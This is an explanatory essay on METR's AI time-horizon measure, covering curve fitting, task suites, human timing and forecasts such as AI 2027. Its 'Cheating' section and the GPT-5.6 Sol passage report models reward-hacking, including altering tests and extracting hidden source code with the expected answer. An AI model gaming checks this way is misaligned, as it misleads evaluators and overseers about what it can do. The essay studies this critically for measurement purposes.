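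Every attempt has to end as a success or a failure, so tasks with a graded score need a pass mark. On RE-Bench, a model passes if it matches the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. The researcher then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

- p is the model's chance of success on a task.
- t is the length of the task in human time.
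- h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%.
- β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

This is nearly the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on the time people need rather than inferring it from the models' scores, so the scale's unit has a meaning outside the test. The method assumes that human time is a good guide to what is hard for machines. On average across models it is a fair guide, since the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in success rates between tasks in Kwa and colleagues' data.

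To get an interval for the horizon, the researcher repeats the whole fit 10,000 times on resampled data, drawing task families at random, then tasks within them, then runs of those tasks. The interval is wide if the horizon changes a lot with the tasks drawn. Plotting the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date gives the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, though the figure depends on the period chosen.

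"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" also analyses transcripts of 31 failed attempts by a GPT-4 model from late 2023 and 32 by o1, from about a year later. The GPT-4 model failed 12 times by repeating an action that wasn't working, and o1 only twice. Failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks. Still, some of the growth in horizons seems to come from models recovering better from their own mistakes, which is part of adaptability.

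### An example: Claude Opus 4.5

On the original tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the slope, β. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so the formula gives β × (ln 289 − ln 27) = ln 4, and β is 0.58. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by a third.

The same curve can give a horizon for any success rate, but the estimate becomes less reliable the further that rate is from 50%. The formula gives just under two minutes for 95% and about seven seconds for 99%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

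*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, has a simpler explanation of why success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of going fatally wrong in every minute of human working time that a task contains. Longer tasks then fail more often just because they contain more minutes. Success has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and the half-life is the 50% horizon:

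p = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Its chance of success is 80% on tasks 0.322 times as long as its half-life, which for Claude Opus 4.5 is 93 minutes. METR's figure is 27 minutes, less than a third of that. The table compares the two curves at other task lengths.

| Length of task | METR's logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
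|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% | 98% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 3% |

METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5 is flatter than a constant failure rate would predict, because the model fails more short tasks and completes more long ones. This would happen if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so that some short tasks are too hard for the model and some long ones are easy. METR has direct evidence of such differences from GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, it would pass all six attempts on only one task in 64. So GPT-5's success depends much more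 on the task than on chance during the attempt. A constant failure rate might still describe each task separately, but one half-life per model is too simple.

The 80% horizon is weaker evidence, because METR's curve has only two parameters. METR (2026) explained that the curve therefore can't fit its top and bottom separately. If a model improves on very long tasks, the whole curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model does no worse on short tasks. Something like this may have happened with Claude Opus 4.5. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5 had horizons of 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 more than doubled the 50% figure but added only two minutes to the 80% figure. METR would prefer a more flexible curve, and describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*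 refits the data with a Bayesian model and puts the error in the 80% horizons at an order of magnitude.

Ord's prediction for GPT-5 would be 44 minutes, which is also too long, but by less. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would make it 3.1 times shorter. A constant failure rate was a reasonable approximation in 2025, but it has become a poor one for the strongest systems.

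### The newer task suites

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised version of the measure. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definitions or human completion times of 53 more. Some of the old tasks had been confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. The new version has 228 tasks, made up of 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and 66 very short steps, the same number of short steps as before, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31.

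METR also moved its evaluations to Inspect, open-source software developed by the UK AI Security Institute. The change of software had a small effect on the results. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with METR's earlier software and 78 minutes with Inspect.

The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
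|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |
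| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 719 (about 300 to 3,960) |

All the new estimates for these models are within the old intervals, but the estimate for GPT-4 fell by 35% and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. Horizons since 2023 doubled every 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 days on the old ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. A researcher who repeated the procedure with equally sensible tasks could get a doubling time that differed by a month.

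In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that restrains the slope of the fitted curve. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is now 293 minutes. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in the table's last row, fell from 14 and a half hours to about 12.

METR's next set of tasks came in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with results for public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which drew on an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment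 than on coding. Longer tasks can measure longer time horizons, but they make human completion times harder to establish, because somebody has to spend days or weeks doing a task to time it.

### Running out of long tasks

Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, the length at which it would fail half the time is near or beyond that of the longest tasks tested, and a few tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. The interval around the estimate then widens, mostly upwards. Claude Opus 4.5 had an upper bound 4.4 times its estimate on the original tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 had twice as many long tasks, which reduced this to 2.3 times. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 could do most of the longest tasks in that set too, and its upper bound was more than five times its estimate.

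Its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. That thirteenfold range equals 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. David Rein of METR warned readers at the time: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical accident, which is fair for that one model.

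METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the growth rate than in any individual model's horizon. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together. This reasoning holds only if the tasks cover the whole range of models, and suitable tasks are missing for the newest ones.

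### Cheating

A model cheats, or "reward-hacks", when it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, for example by altering the tests that check its work. METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review suspicious runs before METR decides their scores.

Researchers must choose how to score runs in which a model cheats, and on long tasks this choice can affect the measured horizon more than the model's honest performance does. Suppose a hypothetical model has the same slope as Claude Opus 4.5 and, on eight-hour tasks, succeeds honestly in 40% of its runs, cheats in 30% and fails in 30%. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40% and its horizon is 4 hours. If researchers discard the runs with cheating, the rate is 57% and the horizon is 13 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon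 is 34 hours.

The scoring rule made an even bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours depending on the rule used. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for anyone who wants the work done, but it may underestimate the model, because a run that ended in cheating might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had not been there. The published intervals don't reflect the effect of the scoring rule, because resampling the tasks and runs doesn't change the rule. Readers can see this effect only if METR reports the horizon under more than one rule.

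### How good are the human times?

Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, only 5 have measured times, and the other 26 have estimates. Estimates can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task its author contributed, for which METR's data put the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

Measured times can also mislead, because METR averages only those from successful attempts. The contributor compares two imaginary tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and one that takes 1 to 100. If people rarely keep going for more than 10 hours, few of the slower finishes on the second task are recorded, and the two tasks get about the same measured length.

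At the end of November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which treated the human times as uncertain and carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and the trend. This widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a failed attempt is evidence that a task takes longer than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

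Multiplying every human time by the same number multiplies every horizon by that number too, so the time between doublings stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend. For example, ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make the times for those tasks too short, but he could not test this.

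As a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose the people who did the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-minute tasks. The slower group would have needed 32 hours for the long tasks, so the models' progress from a one-minute horizon would amount to 10.9 doublings in the same period instead of 9.9. The true doubling time would then be about 9% shorter than the measured one. Even a bias this large would leave the growth exponential, and correcting for it would make the estimated growth faster.

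### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The best-known objection to the whole approach comes from *The latest AI scaling graph*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They praised METR's tasks as diverse, interesting and carefully built, and called the technical report responsible for the most part, but they thought the premise was flawed. They found it strange to rate a problem's difficulty by how long an expert takes to solve it, and then to rate a machine by the length of the problems it gets right half the time. They also accused METR of dropping the report's qualifications in its blog and tweets. By then people were using the graph to predict that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest intellectual tasks that take over an hour.

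For some tasks, the time a person needs is a poor guide to how hard the task is for a machine. Ord mentions simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics, which are quick for people but hard for AI systems. Other tasks would take a person an extremely long time and a machine very little. A single horizon for all intellectual work would therefore mean very little. METR also rejects that reading, and states on its own page that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can do everything a person can do in two hours.

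The objection is weaker against the narrower claim about software tasks, where length predicts success reasonably well, but the relation isn't uniform. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty does rise steadily over most of the range but stays nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

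GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour in February 2025. Much of that increase came in the flat stretch, where difficulty barely rises with task length, so a small improvement in a model lengthens its horizon a lot. The flat stretch can't explain the continued fast growth after early 2025, because that growth has been on tasks whose difficulty does rise with length.

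The shape of the logistic curve is a smaller concern for the trend. One commenter on the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* observed that many other curves fit the relation between task length and success, and that the exponential trend holds with all sorts of them.

### Whose time, and what kind of task?

Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His two main complaints were that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its staff's peers doing them.

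Kwa and colleagues had reported that most of the people they used had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. These people were skilled but, like a new employee or a freelancer, did not know the project each task belonged to. To test how much this matters, the researchers gave some of METR's own software problems to both outside contractors and the people who maintained the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held across the suite, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes would equal 18 to 64 minutes of an experienced insider's time. Witkin is right that the choice of people has a large effect on the level of the horizons, but it could produce the trend only if the bias differed greatly between short and long tasks.

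Witkin's main evidence on realism is METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. Every task has automatic scoring, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such differences by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

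That is a good but partial answer. Even the messiest of these tasks had a scoring program, so the comparison can't cover work that no program can score. Data from companies that build AI suggest a large gap between performance on test tasks and on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported a 46% success rate for its agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, and Naam calculates from such data that real horizons at 80% success are dozens of times shorter than METR's trend implies.

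### Do other fields show the same growth?

Kwa and colleagues also found exponential growth on tasks other than METR's when they applied their method to the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The doubling time was about 70 days, roughly half the 143 days they got from their own tasks with models from 2024. Part of the difference probably arises because annotators estimated how long the SWE-bench Verified tasks take people. The annotators imagined an engineer who already knew the code, and they underestimated the times for the easiest tasks most. This makes the weaker models' horizons look too short and the growth too fast.

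METR later compared a wider range of fields and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons themselves differed greatly. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A doubling time measured in one field might therefore apply in another, but the horizon in software gives almost no indication of the horizon elsewhere.

In a reply published by Transformer, Witkin argued that the other benchmarks in the wider comparison share the faults of METR's and so can't confirm it independently. He said that many of their human completion times are annotators' guesses, their tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI companies train their models hard for all of them.

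Training for the benchmarks would be the most serious of these shared faults, because companies can spend more on it each year. If they did, horizons would lengthen in every field with a popular benchmark but improve much less in fields without one. Guesses that are all too high or too low by the same factor would shift a field's horizons without creating growth, and unrealistic tasks would create growth only if they became easier every year relative to real ones.

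## Fitting a growth curve and projecting it

Forecasting from a list of time horizons requires choosing which models to include, which years to cover and what kind of curve to fit. The measurements don't determine these choices, and any one of them can change the forecast by more than the published margins of error.

### Which models count

METR fits its trend only to frontier models, those that set a new record when they came out. In its January 2026 release, 11 of the 14 models qualified. Using only these models makes sense for a question about the best available systems, but a model is more likely to set a record if its estimate happens to be too high, and this bias is larger when the estimates are noisier. The estimates have become noisier as the horizons have grown, so the newest points are probably the most inflated, which would make the trend look somewhat too steep.

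Including models that developers haven't released can change the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on such models and, as Naam reports, estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could still argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but the internal models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart with several selections of models and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have little besides the chart to help them choose between these interpretations.

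### Which years count

METR published three doubling times in January 2026, each from a fit with a different start date. The last column of the table shows Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes projected forward one year, to November 2026.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Projected 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
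| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

The longest projection is almost five times the shortest, although all three fits end with the same models. Fitting over a long period averages out the noise in individual models, but it also averages over changes in how developers build them. A short period avoids that problem but leaves few data points. Kwa and colleagues had only six models when they suggested in 2025 that growth had sped up in 2024.

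A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and predicts that it will return to seven months during 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' spending on compute. Even if it does, two years at the faster pace would make horizons about ten times longer than two years at the seven-month pace. A reader commented that growth in the 80% horizon seems to have slowed already, rising steeply until o3 and then returning to its earlier rate. The 80% figures are too uncertain to establish this, but they are a reason not to assume the fastest rate will last.

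Later measurements are closer to the faster rates' projections but too uncertain to rule out the slowest. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the three rates projected horizons of 7, 8 and 10 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, but its interval of 5 to 66 hours includes all three projections. For Claude Mythos Preview, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. For spring 2026, the slowest rate projects about 9 hours and the fastest between 15 and 19, both within that interval.

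GPT-5.6 Sol's result in June might have shown which growth rate fit best. By then, the slowest rate predicted a time horizon of 11 hours and the fastest predicted 28. But METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon is 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, which matches the slowest rate, and 71 hours if METR discards those runs, which is far above the fastest.

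### Carrying the error forward

A projection contains errors from the starting level and from the growth rate, and only the growth-rate error grows with time. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. At these two extremes, a starting level of 320 minutes becomes 57 hours or 26 hours after one year, a ratio of 2.2, which rises to 11 after three years. The interval for the starting level runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a ratio of 4.3 that stays the same throughout the projection.

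The two errors are easier to combine when both are expressed in doublings. The starting interval is 2.1 doublings wide, and the growth rate adds 1.1 doublings of width each year. If the errors are independent, their combined width after one year is √(2.1² + 1.1²), or about 2.4 doublings, so the upper end of the projection is about five times the lower end. After three years, it is about 16 times the lower end.

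The errors aren't fully independent, because all the models are tested on the same tasks. A better procedure is to extend the resampling used for each horizon's interval to the trend, by refitting the trend on every resample, projecting it forward and reporting the spread of the projections.

This still doesn't account for the choice of period. The estimates of 196.5 and 88.6 days both lie outside the interval of 107 to 161 days, because that interval covers only the uncertainty in a fit to one period. A forecaster who doesn't know which period resembles the future should project from several and show the results together.

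### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

All these projections assume exponential growth, but the horizon may be following a sigmoid. If the ceiling is 100 times today's level, the sigmoid is 7% below the exponential after three doublings, 24% below after five and 56% below after seven. Five doublings take 1.8 years at 131 days each. One model's measured horizon couldn't distinguish the two curves at that point, because the uncertainty can be larger than the 24% gap. For Claude Opus 4.5, the lower bound is 47% below METR's estimate.

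Forecasters could instead watch for a lengthening doubling time. A sigmoid's growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A quarter of the way to the ceiling, the rate is a quarter lower than at the start and the doubling time is a third longer. Halfway up, at the inflection point, the rate has halved and the curve begins to flatten on an ordinary scale. But METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is uncertain by about a fifth in each direction, and a fit averages over several years, so forecasters could easily miss a recent slowing of a quarter.

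Kwa and colleagues tried a sigmoid and reported an inflection point far in the future. But *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and estimates that the inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

### Base models and reasoning

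Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason why growth might look exponential and yet be about to slow. They split capability into two technologies that multiply each other:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

- h is the 50% horizon of a model released on date d.
- b(d) is the capability of the base model, which comes from its size, its data and any training other than reasoning.
- r(d) is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it.
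- γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale of the two contributions.

Because the parts multiply, total growth can continue after one of them stops growing. If base models no longer improve but the reasoning factor triples every year, horizons still triple every year. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points grows roughly exponentially, though at a falling rate, until the last inflection point, and then levels off. On this account, reasoning became the main source of growth as base models approached their ceiling, and growth will end unless another source replaces reasoning.

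They tried sigmoids, exponentials and splines (flexible curves made of polynomial pieces) as shapes for b and r. The table compares these with METR's exponential and their own plain sigmoid. The last column is the root mean squared error, a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoid | 204 | 14 minutes |
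| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both spline | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

This ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Ge and colleagues caution that the errors are in-sample, meaning that they scored each curve on the same AI models they had used to fit it. They add that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's curve, which makes a close fit easier, and that they and METR used different fitting criteria.

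The error in the last row depends heavily on the fitting criterion. The two-part exponential becomes an ordinary exponential as γ₂ approaches zero, so with suitable settings its error could be at least as small as METR's. Its error is eight times larger because Ge and colleagues chose the settings that best explained individual task results, rather than those that minimized the error in minutes. Measuring error in minutes also gives most of the weight to the newest models. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max adds about ten times as much squared error as a 100% error on GPT-4.

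A newer model has since exceeded the ceiling implied by the plain sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, in this case June 2025. The horizons of o3 and GPT-5, released on either side of that date, put the frontier at about 1.9 hours on METR's original tasks and 2.7 hours on the newer ones, so the ceiling would be roughly 4 or 5.5 hours. Within a year, the lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was 8.5 hours.

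The two-part sigmoid is harder to test because it stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026. It places the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Both curves were too low by July. Continuing the long-run trend from GPT-5's 138 minutes gives about seven hours for that month, and Mythos Preview had passed that months earlier.

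The period after July matters most for this model, but the evidence from it is limited. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found some capabilities still on an exponential path. OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Both findings count against an early plateau, though neither excludes a gradual slowing. The projection also holds only if there is no new breakthrough, by which Ge and colleagues mean an advance that improves models as much as reasoning did. If growth continued, a defender of the model could suppose that such a breakthrough had occurred and add a third sigmoid to account for it.

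Their broader claim still stands. They said that the data available in February 2026 couldn't rule out a plateau, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

### Doublings that get shorter

Growth could also depart from the exponential in the other direction. Suppose the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take

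T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10T × (1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time approaches 10T, ten times the length of the first doubling. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, and the horizon becomes infinite at the end of it. If the first doubling takes four months, this happens after 40 months. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, it happens after 80 months, and if each takes 15% less, it happens after 27 months.

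| Time passed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2 | 2 |
| 3T | 8 | 10 |
| 5T | 32 | 96 |
| 7T | 128 | about 2,750 |
| 9T | 512 | about 3.8 million |
| 10T | 1,024 | infinite |

After three of the original doubling times, the two curves differ by less than a third, which is well within the error of a recent horizon. So the data can't rule out either a ceiling or an explosion.

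An infinite horizon could describe a system that completes software projects of any length. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, considered this possibility on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Several people couldn't usefully split a one-hour debugging task, because each step depends on the one before. A month of work divides more easily, and teams nearly always break projects of several years into smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and assign pieces to the rest, and together they might make steady progress on a project of any size.

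Cotra doubts that long projects can be fully split into short ones, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But if long projects do consist of shorter ones, time horizons should start to grow super-exponentially once agents can handle the typical piece. That growth would partly reflect how human work divides up, and the agents' underlying ability might be rising no faster than before.

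### AI 2027 and its successor

The best-known use of shrinking doubling times is *AI 2027*, a scenario released in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI systems take over all coding and then advance to superintelligence during 2027. The accompanying timelines forecast gave considerable weight to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

The blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecast later that year. He objected that the group had given little justification for the curve, and that the curve reaches infinity in a finite time, which largely determines the answer. By the formula above, going from 320 minutes to a task of about a month takes five doublings, or 4.1T. A system with a horizon a thousand times shorter, about 20 seconds, needs ten more doublings but only 3.8T more time. With a constant doubling time, those ten doublings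 would take 10T. The forecast therefore depends little on the measured starting point. The forecasters conceded some faults and revised their model, but they still considered super-exponential growth a serious possibility.

In December 2025 they released a successor, the AI Futures Model. It ties the time horizon to effective compute instead of directly to calendar time, so slower compute growth delays its milestones. The main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

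The new model still allows doubling times to shrink, through an adjustable parameter. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing this one parameter, out of 33, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model has eight parameters, which makes it easier to see where a result comes from but doesn't make the result more accurate.

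The forecasters have revised their dates several times since. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut its estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of that change came from new measurements and part from a new opinion about what they imply, and a forecast should report the two separately.

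By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had come close to accepting their critics' main point. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they described "huge weaknesses" in their use of time horizons. They didn't know which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how super-exponential the trend should be.

They therefore added two other methods, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers. They preferred the second, which extrapolates the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the excess is 0.5, and one doubling brings it to 1, which means engineers work twice as fast. The forecaster no longer has to choose a horizon, but still has to assume that the excess keeps doubling at a known rate.

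Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November, after METR assessed Anthropic. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was perhaps responsible for 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expected that a superhuman AI researcher, good enough for a company to do without its human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

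They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. METR's own range is a good reason for caution, because METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The excess over 1 is 0.3 at the bottom of that range and 2 at the top, so extrapolating the excess would give very different dates.

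### Scoring a projection

The fairest test of a growth curve is to fit it to early data and check it against results that the forecaster hadn't seen. Kwa and colleagues, for example, estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days over the long run, but noted that the pace since 2024 might be closer to a doubling every three to five months. The newest model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025.

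For nine months later, the long-run rate predicts 140 minutes and a four-month doubling time predicts 264. METR measured 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks. The errors are best counted in doublings, so that predicting half the true value is as bad as predicting twice that value. The long-run trend was too low by one doubling and the four-month trend by about an eighth of one. The result favours the faster rate, though the measured interval, 110 to 1,268 minutes, contains both predictions.

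A complicated curve should also have to predict better than a simple one. The plain sigmoid of Ge and colleagues allows a time horizon of at most about 5.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was too low by at least 1.1 doublings. A straight line on the logarithmic scale, starting from Opus 4.5 and doubling every 131 days, was too low by 0.6 doublings. The sigmoid had fitted the earlier data more closely, but the line had the advantage of using one more model's result.

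Forecasters should state their intervals in advance too, as Cotra did in January 2026. Her median for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would exceed 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. A month later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours. She also doubted that METR could build tasks to measure a horizon that long. Forecasters should therefore name a second measure in case the first one saturates, because nobody can learn which method works from a forecast that can't be checked.

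Panels of forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This one result doesn't discredit the 8.6% forecast, but it is stronger evidence against the 2.3% forecast.

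*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario. They judged that by early 2026 quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. At 65% of the predicted pace, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The estimate depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58% to 66%, while the median of the individual predictions is 84%. With more data in July, their preliminary figure rose to about 75%.

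The scenario is far less accurate when judged by the length of real research tasks that AI systems can complete. Naam calculates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that the original *AI 2027* curve was more than 100 times too high. Its creators expected some gap because they based the curve on METR's kind of task and knew that real work might be harder. But a hundredfold error is between six and seven doublings, which would take more than two years even if horizons on real work doubled every four months.

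## Modelling what drives the growth

A forecast with shrinking doubling times needs a cause for the acceleration, and the usual candidate is AI itself. If AI systems do part of the research that produces their successors, each improvement should bring the next one sooner, a process called recursive self-improvement. Whether growth would become explosive or only somewhat faster depends on how much further progress each improvement produces.

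### Returns on reinvestment

According to Genewein and colleagues, Ray Solomonoff, one of the earliest AI researchers, was the first to discuss hyperbolic growth in self-improving AI, in 1985. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows. In the simplest case, a system that improves at 10% a year improves at 20% a year once its capability has doubled.

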